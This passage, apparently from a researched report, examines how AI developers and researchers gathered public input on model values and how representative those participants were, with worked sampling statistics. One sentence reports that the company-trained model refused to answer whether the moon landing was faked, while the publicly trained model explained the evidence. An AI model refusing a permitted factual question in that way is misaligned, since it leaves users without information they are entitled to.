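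The researchers kept only 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, and reworded others. For example, they cut a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. This was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but it kept a participant's view on a moral question out of any vote that affected the outcome.

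To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, more than the stated number of participants, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.) A statement's score is the estimated probability that a member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

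GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 79% of all voters support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so the constitution would include only the second statement.

The researchers based the cut-off mainly on the size of Anthropic's constitution, not on a level of consensus. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length and density so that the same training method would work on both.

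*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus protects a minority only if its members vote alike, differ from everyone else and are numerous enough for the software to detect. Twenty farmworkers would be counted as part of whichever large group they most resembled. A minority's concern can still succeed if other people share it. Three statements asking for AI that works for people with disabilities became a principle because both opinion groups supported the idea.

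The method also tends to leave out questions on which people disagree. One of the researchers' starting statements put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups to enter the constitution. On a typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues take this gap as a sign of common ground but acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

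Three people then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The final document had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's own document. The final document emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Some principles gave little guidance, such as one that favoured the more "convenient" response.

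### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own, which Huang and colleagues call the standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seed. Both models had the same design as Claude Instant 1.2, a small model from 2023 that is long out of date, but the results are still useful as evidence about the method.

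The two models were almost equally capable. The public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language, and the standard model answered 72.4%. On school mathematics problems, the public model scored 85.6% and the standard model 85.2%.

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. The principle about accessibility may explain that, but Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

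In 500 head-to-head comparisons, human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The standard model scored 22 Elo points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant. The results table labels the row "harmfulness", but according to the discussion, a higher score is better.

On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American opinion than the standard model's, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, and a model that declines to give opinions will not closely match the views of the people who asked for it. A developer who judged the model by its match with opinion polls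 would have counted this as a failure.

The public model was more direct on factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Examples like this suggest that the constitution affected the model, but the researchers wrote some of their prompts to bring out differences. They had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow a specific principle.

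### STELA

Google DeepMind's STELA project, described earlier, used conversation instead of a mass vote. Bergman and colleagues divide the project into four stages.

The first stage produced material to discuss. The researchers hired four specialists, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, through a commercial expert network. Each listed themes and examples of hateful speech about one of the four groups. A language model then generated hundreds of conversations on each theme, writing both the user's and the chatbot's messages. The researchers chose six to ten ambiguous conversations for each session.

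In the second stage, an outside vendor recruited 12 women, nine Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians, who were paid $75 an hour. Participants rated the sample conversations and gave their reasons, then discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated them again. Each group had two sessions, with different participants in each. In the first session, the moderator asked what was missing from the examples, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second.

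In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia wanted a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot first said the engineer was likely to qualify, then took this back after learning that the engineer had worked for five years. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it could not judge and referred the engineer to someone who could. Another worried that a discouraging answer might put someone off higher education.

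In the third stage, two researchers separately turned participants' comments into draft rules, then compared their drafts and merged similar rules. They also kept rules that only one of them had found. In the fourth stage, four experts checked the wording against what participants had said. The rules were also reviewed for conflicts with law and human rights, but the researchers left the suggestions from that review out of the published rules.

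Six of the participants' 38 rules dealt with intellectual humility, such as not making assumptions about a user, compared with four of Claude's 57. All 11 of Llama 2's rules were about avoiding harm. The participants produced no rules about human rights or about AI putting human interests before its own, while Claude had nine on each. The sample conversations gave participants little reason to raise those subjects, so the lack of rules doesn't show that they cared less about them.

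Some rules were specific to one group. Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour. All four groups wanted accurate information with sources. A survey could have found the demand for accuracy, but the discussions also supplied reasons and examples that a developer could use in instructions to annotators.

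The vendor selected participants by demographic category, and they were strangers to each other, despite the "community-centred" label. They had to speak fluent English, which excluded some of the Latino and Southeast Asian people most likely to have trouble with an English-language chatbot. They identified themselves by two letters to protect their privacy. An immigrants' association could have offered sessions in other languages among people who already knew each other, although its members might have found it harder to disagree with people they would see again.

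Bergman and colleagues do not call STELA fully participatory, because participants did not use the chatbot themselves or write the rules. Participants also did not have to reach agreement. The project therefore collected several communities' reactions to a problem that the researchers and their experts had chosen.

### Alignment assemblies and the Global Dialogues

Collective Constitutional AI was one of five pilots that the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023 as "alignment assemblies", its term for structured public processes on how AI should behave or how institutions should govern it. Participants in an alignment assembly do not have to meet, and those in Collective Constitutional AI, the Anthropic pilot, never did.

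The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes the other four. One asked participants from the White House's Summit for Democracy about the effects of generative AI on democracy. Another, with OpenAI, ranked the AI risks that most concerned the US public. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used an existing public consultation process, vTaiwan, to discuss government policy on AI. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of copyright licences, asked how it should respond to the use of openly licensed work in AI training.

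The overview covers the questions in much more detail than recruitment. It explains where the summit participants came from and describes the Anthropic group as representative, but does not explain how the organizers of the other three pilots found participants. This makes it hard to judge what "the public" means in each case.

The Creative Commons assembly comes closest to a community organization consulting the people around it. But Creative Commons was deciding its own policy, not passing on other people's values to an AI developer, so it had a reason to listen and the power to act on what it heard. A charity that hosts a discussion for a technology company usually has a reason to listen but lacks that power.

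After the pilots, the Collective Intelligence Project set up a regular international process. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, participants come from the crowdwork platform Prolific and join sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, software for large online discussions. Some questions stay the same each time so researchers can track changes in opinion. Others concern a specific decision or come from partners, who may be AI companies, governments or civil-society organizations.

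This lets organizations influence which questions are asked without recruiting or choosing the respondents. A faith group, for example, could submit a question about how a chatbot should discuss prayer, and people in many countries would answer it. But the answers would come only from Prolific users, who may have little in common with the group's members.

Partners can also become a "committed audience", which means they promise to consider the results when making decisions, but are not obliged to follow them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute did this for the earlier assemblies.

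### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI paid outside teams to develop a wider range of methods. Its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, announced in May 2023, attracted nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams with members from 12 countries.

Recruitment was one of the main difficulties. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how AI models behaved. A company that relies on such people may overestimate how happy the public is with its product. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to digital technology, partly because the recruitment platforms did not cover them.

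The team from Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, held focus groups online and in person. Participants spoke languages such as Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, which speech-recognition software transcribed poorly, and meeting in person did not solve this problem. A local organization could have supplied a note-taker, but the team would then have depended on that person's summary of what people said.

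Another team, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform that pays African creative workers for contributing information about their designs and backgrounds. Payment gives people a reason to take part even if they aren't enthusiastic about AI, but they still have to find the platform and be able to use it.

Several teams looked for proposals that opposing groups could both accept. In the Collective Dialogues project, every policy guideline from the US sessions, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. A few people in each session strongly opposed any restriction on what an AI assistant may answer, but they were outvoted. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a developer who consults people only once, through any channel, may record opinions that soon change.

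How much people agree also depends on the statements put to them. In vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, another of the ten projects, 307 of 389 statements in a worldwide exercise to set priorities reached at least 70% agreement. Only two of 51 statements from a group of young people, on regional and cultural differences in AI, reached that level. Both the subject and the participants differed, so it is unclear which mattered more. But the figures suggest that participants in the Anthropic experiment might not have agreed as broadly on more specific questions.

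In January 2024, OpenAI announced a team to build public input into its models. The company later collected public views on its Model Spec through the survey behind CoVal.

### Meta's Community Alignment dataset

Even a representative group cannot express its preferences if the answers it can choose from are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how common this problem is in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked one of four answers to each of 20 everyday chatbot requests.

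The researchers had prepared three of the answers to reflect different values. For example, a reply to a grieving person might appeal to their faith or offer secular comfort. The researchers used two scales from international values research. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival" values) to individual self-expression. People within every country differed widely on both scales.

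In English, nearly all the answers from the 21 language models tested leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. An annotator who wanted a religious answer would usually have had to choose among four secular ones, and the data would have recorded a preference for one of them.

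The researchers got more varied answers by asking a model to write four together and telling it that they should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that reflected survival values rose from 30% to 53%. Training methods that had barely shifted models towards a chosen set of values now worked much better, although the preferences in that experiment came from an AI judge rather than people.

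Meta then used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Of the comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of the choice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where annotators disagree.

The annotators for Zhang and colleagues' dataset came from a data-labelling platform, and community organizations did not recruit them. The full group is not a representative sample, though the dataset includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues thank an external advisory group for reviewing their plans.

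### Who recruited whom

The table covers the projects above. "Not stated" means that the Collective Intelligence Project's overview of the assemblies does not give the information.

| Project | Who found the participants | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | PureSpectrum, a survey company | 1,002 US adults who had recently read about and discussed generative AI |
| STELA | An outside vendor | 44 people from four US demographic groups |
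| Assembly on AI and democracy | Organizers drew on the White House's Summit for Democracy | Summit participants |
| Assembly with OpenAI on AI risks | Not stated | Members of the US public |
| Assembly with Taiwan's digital ministry | Not stated | Not stated |
| Assembly with Creative Commons | Not stated | Not stated |
| Global Dialogues | Prolific, a crowdwork platform | People in many countries |
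| Democratic Inputs to AI | Ten separate teams, often through online platforms | Varied by team |
| Community Alignment survey | YouGov, a polling company | 15,000 people in five countries |
| Community Alignment dataset | A data-labelling platform | 3,603 annotators in the same five countries |

### What organizations could have added or distorted

Projects that avoided community organizations still had gatekeepers, the people who decide who takes part and which views get through. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers set the screening questions, discarded about three-quarters of the statements and chose the cut-off. They published their data and criteria, so others can check many of these choices. A charity that selects participants by phoning people it knows would find it much harder to leave such a record.

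Organizations could most obviously have helped with the people the screening questions excluded. Huang and colleagues recommend more education about AI for communities that have had little contact with it, more time for discussion, and changes to suit local language and norms. A union or an adult-education charity could provide this at a meeting its members already attend.

Community organizations could also have improved the choices put to participants. Meta's researchers wrote answers to fit two academic scales of values. A congregation could have said what its members find comforting after a death, which might be neither a general reference to faith nor the secular alternative. None of the 75 public principles settles whether a chatbot should advise an unpaid farmworker to confront an employer who also owns the worker's housing. A legal-aid charity could have raised that case and asked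 participants to decide it.

The same organizations could have distorted the result. For example, an advocacy group could have brought enough supporters to the Anthropic vote to form a third opinion group. A statement with 95% support in each of the original groups would score about 0.90 without the new group, but only about 0.09, far below the cut-off, if 10% of the new group agreed. A measure designed to protect minorities would let one well-organized group veto almost any principle. It is much harder for a group to fill a paid survey sample with its supporters.

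Organizations can also shape opinions before anyone votes. An immigrants' rights group that recruits for a session on chatbots might first explain the risks of surveillance, and participants might then ask for stronger privacy rules. The group could be giving them information they lacked or pressuring them to adopt its position. DeepMind's experts influenced STELA in a similar way when they chose the themes. A developer can reduce the problem by having organizations with different aims prepare the material together, and by asking participants for their views before and after the discussion, as STELA did.

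### The turn to assemblies in 2026

In 2026, several advocates of public participation called for people to meet and deliberate about AI instead of answering companies' questions online. They disagree about who should convene the meetings and how to choose the participants.

In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, by noting that polls can only broadly indicate what the public thinks of competing proposals for regulating AI. A citizens' assembly instead gives a group of people several days to examine proposals and write recommendations.

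In a Japanese television interview summarized in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang welcomed the growth of AI capabilities but asked whether society's ability to check for damage could keep pace. Tang wanted those checks to be open and verifiable, and said developers must make sure AI understands that it lives "within communities that already exist". Assemblies could be one way to carry out the checks. Tang's argument also supports a role for community organizations, which may notice damage to their members before a randomly selected group would.

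In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both leading AI companies and national governments. Her proposal goes well beyond the alignment assemblies, where the companies were partners and participants often discussed how the companies' products should behave.

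National and regional assemblies on AI already exist. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 citizens produced 20 proposals in November 2025. The organizers also surveyed 734 residents so they could compare the assembly's proposals with the views of a larger group.

The Citizens' Track on AI, an international campaign, wants to connect assemblies of this kind with smaller ones that communities hold themselves. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data. According to the group's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), the campaign grew out of meetings that began in March 2026 and drew on a similar campaign about climate change. The supporters listed on the campaign's website are mainly research institutes,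 democracy organizations and technology groups, rather than unions or congregations.

The campaign published a white paper in time for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. According to Davies's summary in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaigners ask political leaders to create "docking points", places in the decision-making process where officials must hear and consider the results of public deliberation. They ask funders to support both local assemblies and the institutions that would link them to global decisions. The campaigners hope to influence AI models as well as policy, but their specific requests are mostly about policy. They also published a collection of more than 80 examples of public participation in AI, according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026).

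The campaign's main practical project is a toolkit for "community assemblies". The Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes' *CSPO Events* defines these as independently organized gatherings where people learn about AI, discuss it and choose messages and actions to take forward. The organizers held design workshops in September and planned to write the toolkit in October.

*Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) distinguishes three formats. A community conversation lasts up to three hours and is open to anyone. A community assembly takes one or two days, and the organizers invite 15 to 50 people with diversity in mind. A citizens' assembly lasts four to six days, with 30 to 100 people chosen by lottery. A local group could run a community conversation with little preparation, but a citizens' assembly needs professional facilitators and expert speakers.

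Davies tried the shortest format with the Women's Institute in Randwick, an English village. The Women's Institute is a network of local women's groups that hold regular meetings, often with a guest speaker. The Randwick group provided 31 participants, mostly aged 40 to 80, and a slot at its monthly meeting in the village hall. Unlike the people in the Anthropic experiment, they did not need to have read about AI beforehand. Most of those who guessed when ChatGPT came out guessed years too early.

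The women chose pictures that matched their feelings about AI, watched a demonstration and discussed possible futures in small groups. Davies had planned for them to vote on messages to industry, government and their community, but the hour ended first. Fifteen people handed in written messages, which the group didn't discuss for lack of time. The session gives some evidence that an existing group can start a conversation about AI, but less that an hour is enough to reach a considered view.

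It also showed how easily a facilitator can influence the result. Davies had asked the groups to imagine gradual improvements, to avoid both utopias and disasters. Some participants felt that this pushed them towards using AI and left little room to reject it. One said afterwards that the presentation had been too positive. Davies had not intended this, and reported the criticism so that the toolkit could address it.

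A campaign that collects messages from hundreds of such meetings will also need to know where the messages came from. Davies is developing a standard record of who took part, how, where and when, but has found it difficult even to confirm that a meeting took place. Participants may not consent to photographs, and a photograph proves little without a reliable date. An AI developer who receives a summary from a distant organization would have the same difficulty confirming how many people attended.

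## How representative are people reached through organizations?

People reached through community organizations are usually a poor basis for estimating how common a view is in a group, such as what share of farmworkers want a chatbot to recommend filing a complaint. But they can be a very good source for learning which views and harms exist in the group, including ones a developer's staff have never thought of.

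### Estimating shares and finding the range

Estimating what share of a population holds a view calls for a random sample. People who hold the view then appear in the sample in roughly the same proportion as in the population, and researchers can calculate the likely error. In a sample of 1,000 people, a result near 50% falls within about three percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time.

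A random national sample, like a lottery for a citizens' assembly, contains very few people from any small minority. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 includes about ten of its members, and the margin of error for those ten is about 31 percentage points. The sample may also miss rare experiences entirely. If one in ten members of the group has suffered a particular harm, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten has. With fifty members recruited through an organization, that chance falls to about 0.5%, provided the harm is as common among the people the organization reaches as among the rest of the group.

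Health researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Men who have sex with men in Great Britain* (Prah, Hickson and colleagues, 2016) compared a random survey of the British population with three surveys that recruited such men where they gather. The random survey included 15,162 people interviewed between 2010 and 2012, but only 148 were men aged 18 to 64 who had had sex with a man in the past year. An online survey, advertised on more than 230 websites and at gay venues, reached 15,500 such men in Britain in three months. The other two surveys recruited men in bars, clubs and saunas in London and Scotland. Recruiting through websites and bars raises the same statistical problem as recruiting at a union meeting, even though they are not membership organizations.

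In the random survey, 21% of the men described themselves as heterosexual, compared with 0.3% in the online survey. Anyone planning a health service from the online figures would have concluded that there were almost no such men. The online survey badly underestimated their share, but because it was much larger, it included more of them to learn from, about 46 of 15,500 respondents compared with about 31 of 148 in the random survey. The surveys in bars and clubs each included only about two, so they were poor sources both for estimating the share of heterosexual men and for learning about them.

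Random samples of small groups are also expensive. *PrEP Interest Among Men Who Have Sex with Men in the Netherlands* explains that researchers have to contact and screen many ineligible people to find enough who qualify. Recruiting through organizations avoids most of that work because the people who come to them already have the relevant experience.

### Coverage error

Coverage error arises when a recruitment method cannot reach some members of a population. Its size depends on how many people the method misses and how much their views differ from those of the people it reaches.

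Suppose organizations can reach a share *c* of a community. Call the people they can reach members, and let *m* be the share of members who support some rule for a chatbot. Let *n* be the share of everyone else who supports it. True support in the whole community is c × m + (1 − c) × n, but a survey of members measures only *m*. The error, or bias, is the difference between the two:

bias = m − [c × m + (1 − c) × n] = (1 − c) × (m − n)

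For example, suppose organizations reach 30% of the farmworkers in a region, and a survey of these members measures support for a proposed rule that a chatbot should encourage workers who haven't been paid to complain straight away. The rule has the support of 70% of members, who can count on a union or charity for help, and 50% of other farmworkers. True support is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%, so the survey result is 14 points too high.

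Surveying more members does not reduce this error. With 10,000 members, the survey would give a result between about 69% and 71%, still about 14 points off. A random sample of 13 farmworkers would have a typical error of about the same size, but that error would shrink as the sample grew. The bias falls only if the organizations reach more of the community or if members' views are closer to everyone else's. If the organizations reached 60% of farmworkers, the bias would be 8 points.

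The bias also varies from one question to the next. Members and non-members may agree that a chatbot should use plain language. A survey of members would then give the right answer even if few people belong. They are much more likely to disagree about whether a chatbot should recommend joining a union. A developer therefore cannot assume that members who are representative on one question are representative on another.

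In practice, *c* is smaller than the share of people with any tie to an organization. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* points out that people who rarely go to a venue have almost no chance of being there when researchers visit. In the random British survey, 52% of the men had been to a gay pub, bar or club in the past year, but someone who went only once was unlikely to meet a recruiter. Similarly, a union member who never attends meetings probably won't take part in a discussion held at one.

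Random surveys miss people too. The British survey completed interviews at 57.7% of eligible addresses, and the people who refused may have differed from those who agreed. A survey based on home addresses might have particular trouble reaching seasonal workers who live in cabins on farms. A sample recruited through organizations is therefore usually compared with another imperfect sample, although researchers generally know more about whom a random survey missed because they start from a list.

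### The design effect

Members of the same organization tend to resemble each other. They may live in the same place, do the same job or have heard the same speaker. Each additional member therefore adds less information than someone chosen at random would. The design effect is the factor by which such a clustered sample is less informative than a simple random sample of the same size.

To calculate it, suppose a researcher surveys *k* people from each organization. Let σ² be the variance of individual answers, a measure of how much they differ, and let ρ be the correlation between the answers of two people from the same organization. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than two people from different organizations, and if it is 1, they always answer alike. The variance of the sum of *k* answers has two parts. Each person contributes σ², and each of the k × (k − 1) ordered pairs contributes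 ρσ²:

variance of the sum = kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = kσ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If participants were independent, the variance would be kσ². The expression in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of participants by it gives the number of independent respondents who would be equally informative.

Even a small correlation between the answers of people in the same organization has a large effect on a sample. On a question that divides the population evenly, two strangers give the same answer 50% of the time. With ρ = 0.1, two people from the same organization agree 55% of the time, a difference too small for anyone in the room to notice. The table shows the consequences for samples of different shapes.

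| Sample | Participants | Design effect | Equivalent independent respondents | Margin of error near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 organizations, 50 people each | 1,000 | 5.9 | About 170 | 7.5 points |
| 20 organizations, 500 people each | 10,000 | 50.9 | About 196 | 7.0 points |
| 100 organizations, 10 people each | 1,000 | 1.9 | About 530 | 4.3 points |
| Independent people | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |

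Adding 9,000 people from the same 20 organizations improves the estimate very little. With members this similar, 20 organizations can't provide more information than 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 independent respondents, however many people take part. Adding organizations is much more effective, although each one takes time to find and persuade.

The 0.1 figure is an illustration, and the true value depends on the question and the setting. Discussion probably raises it, because people's views become more similar as they persuade each other. If a meeting raised ρ to 0.3, 20 organizations of 50 people would provide about as much information as 64 independent respondents. Organizers can preserve more information by recording each person's opinion before the discussion, as STELA did.

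The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the organizations at random. Developers more often work with organizations they already know or ones that answer an email. Those organizations may differ from the rest, and the design effect does not measure any resulting error.

Clustering and coverage error can occur together. In the farmworker example, a survey of 50 members from each of 20 organizations would estimate support at 70%, with a range of about 63% to 77% after allowing for the design effect. The true figure of 56% lies outside that range because coverage error shifts the estimate itself, while clustering only makes it less certain.

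### What weighting can and cannot repair

Researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Suppose women are half of all farmworkers but only a quarter of those surveyed. The researcher gives each woman's answer a weight of 2 and each man's a weight of 2/3, so women make up half of the weighted total. If men and women have different views, this removes the error caused by having too few women.

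Weighting makes the result less certain because the result then depends heavily on a few people. With these weights, 100 participants provide about as much information as 75 in a sample that was balanced from the start. Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether.

Weighting also assumes that the people in a category who took part think like those who did not. In the coverage example, suppose that 70% of members and 50% of non-members support the rule, with no difference between men and women in either group. Weighting by sex leaves the estimate at 70%, because the error comes from membership, not sex. Survey panels matched to the census have the same weakness.

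The British health surveys show that such differences can remain large after adjusting for demographics. In the random survey, 22% of the men had taken an HIV test in the past year, compared with 42% in the online survey, 53% in the Scottish venues and 58% in the London venues. Prah and colleagues adjusted for demographic differences such as age and education, which serves the same purpose as weighting. Before the adjustment, the odds of a recent test were 4.85 times as high in the London venues as in the random survey. Afterwards, they were 4.39 times as high. For the online survey, the ratio fell from 2.56 to 2.26.

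The differences became smaller when the researchers compared only men who identified as gay. Identifying as gay has more to do with why a man might visit a gay bar than his age or education does. Weighting works better when researchers measure the traits that lead people to join or attend, but they also need to know how common those traits are in the whole population. A census gives the number of farmworkers over 50, but not the number who trust unions.

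### Who joins organizations

In *Voice and Equality* (1995), the best-known American study of who takes part in civic life, Verba, Schlozman and Brady argued that people stay out because they lack the means, they are not interested or nobody has asked them. The means include money, free time and practical skills such as running a meeting, and better-educated people tend to have more of these. Religious congregations were a partial exception because they gave people with little money or schooling a chance to practise these skills.

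The share of people who belong varies between types of organization. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 9.9% of American wage and salary workers were union members in 2024. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 47% of American adults said they belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque. If a developer used union members' views to estimate those of all workers, the bias would be about 90% of the difference between members' and non-members' average views. If it used congregation members' views to estimate those of all adults, the bias would be about 53% of the corresponding difference. Congregations reach more people, but whether they give a better estimate depends on how much their members' views differ from those of non-members.

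The people whom researchers meet through an organization are often an even narrower group than its members. *How to Promote the Development of Nurses' Moral Competence* reports interviews with 35 representatives of patient associations in six European countries. Thirty of them had a university education, and only three were under 30. Nine were presidents of their associations and 26 were members. This small study shows whom a developer might reach by asking associations to send someone, though it does not describe patient associations in general. Leaders may differ from members in their views as well as their education.

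The data workers in Samiksha's pilot were younger but also mostly university-educated. Education probably makes it easier both to represent a patient association and to do digital work.

### Who is missing from crowdwork

Crowdwork platforms are the obvious alternative, but they also reach only part of the population. According to the research reviewed in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), most crowdworkers are between 18 and 34. Women make up the majority of crowdworkers in the United States but a minority in most other countries.

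*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most careful attempts to recruit a varied group through an online platform. The researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The researchers asked for some conversations about the participants' values and some about controversial subjects. Each person's ratings are linked to their survey answers, so researchers can study how the results depend on who took part. Researchers still use the data, for instance in *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on adapting models to individual users.

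Prolific could supply census-matched samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States. Each sample had 300 people, matched on age, gender and ethnicity, but both samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers could correct only part of the difference. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas to keep European workers from dominating. The resulting sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. Only 10% said they were not at all familiar with language models.

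The sample included people born in 75 countries, but only one African country and two South American countries were represented. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note this gap in their 2026 analysis, which used the participants' written statements, and call the data a step forward but far from globally representative.

Their results also show how the make-up of a sample can affect its findings. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. If such people made up 40% of a sample but 10% of the population, the sample would overstate the demand for truthfulness by about 3 points (0.3 × 11). Weighting by education could correct this error. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for these patterns without a prior hypothesis, so other data might not show them.

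Some values hardly came up in PRISM. Of the 1,500 statements, five asked for something the researchers classed as devout, one mentioned honouring elders and none mentioned forgiveness. The statements were short, so participants may have held such values without mentioning them. But a developer looking for the range of views would learn very little from PRISM about what religious people want from a chatbot, and could learn much more from a few congregations.

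### How the choice of sample changes the chosen model

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew groups from the UK and US samples, and each group chose the model its members rated highest on average. They measured how well that choice suited a wider population, using that population's ratings. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the full sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all at least 45 years old.

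Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Groups drawn from a single demographic category tended to choose models that suited people outside it less well. For example, groups of American men made worse choices for the US sample as a whole than mixed groups of the same size.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. Models chosen by groups of 100 white participants appeared to suit the whole population better than models chosen by 100 representative participants, but they suited non-white people worse. A developer who checked only the overall average would have preferred the all-white group.

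When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they rated it highest only 45% of the time. A perfectly representative sample therefore makes the majority's preference easier to identify, but it does not solve the problem of serving people who disagree.

The participants' backgrounds affected both the subjects they raised and the ratings they gave. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. The instructions also had a strong effect. People wrote more about abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict when they were asked for a controversial subject. Even if a developer weights the ratings well, it may never see the questions that members of a missing group would ask.

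### What practitioners say about their samples

People who build AI systems often know that their participants are not representative. Kim and colleagues report that 70% of the AI practitioners Kallina and Singh interviewed for a 2024 study said their samples lacked inclusivity. They found some groups hard to identify or contact, and people in those groups had little reason to take part. The 70% figure is based on the practitioners' own assessments, not a comparison with population data, and it does not separate recruitment through organizations from other methods.

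*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that companies' contacts with the people affected by their systems did little to support the goals of responsible AI. It relied on ten interviews, and the interviewees were disproportionately male and Western. They probably cared more than most practitioners about involving outsiders, so practice elsewhere in the industry may be worse.

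Some projects leave people out deliberately. Kim and colleagues mention a tool for healthcare workers whose developers did not recruit patients, partly because patients were harder to involve and would be affected only indirectly. An organization can help a developer reach people who are hard to find, but only if the developer has decided that their views matter.

### Do people recruited in different ways give different answers?

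Nobody appears to have asked the same questions about AI values to both people recruited by community organizations and people recruited through an online platform. Such a study would need to compare similar people, such as farmworkers recruited by a union and farmworkers recruited through Prolific. Otherwise, differences in their answers could be due to occupation rather than how they were recruited.

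*Public preferences for corporate social responsibility activities in the pharmaceutical industry*, a Korean study, surveyed 1,000 members of a commercial survey panel and 298 people from patient organizations. Any difference between the groups' answers could come from the organizations' influence or from the experience of illness. Adding patients from the commercial panel would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Recruiting through the organizations was also harder. The researchers met their target for the panel but reached only 60% of their target of 500 for the organizations.

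The closest comparison involving a labelling task is ten years old. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, then gave the same tweets to workers on the platform CrowdFlower. Perhaps surprisingly, the activists labelled only about 15% of the tweets as racist, sexist or both, while the CrowdFlower workers, by majority vote, labelled 26% that way.

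Agreement between the workers and the activists depended on how Waseem combined the workers' answers. The workers' majority verdicts scored 0.34 against the activists' labels, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.70 when Waseem considered only tweets on which all the workers agreed. Waseem therefore suggests using platform workers for the clear cases and asking experts mainly about the ones workers disagree on. A developer could use this arrangement to save a community organization's time.

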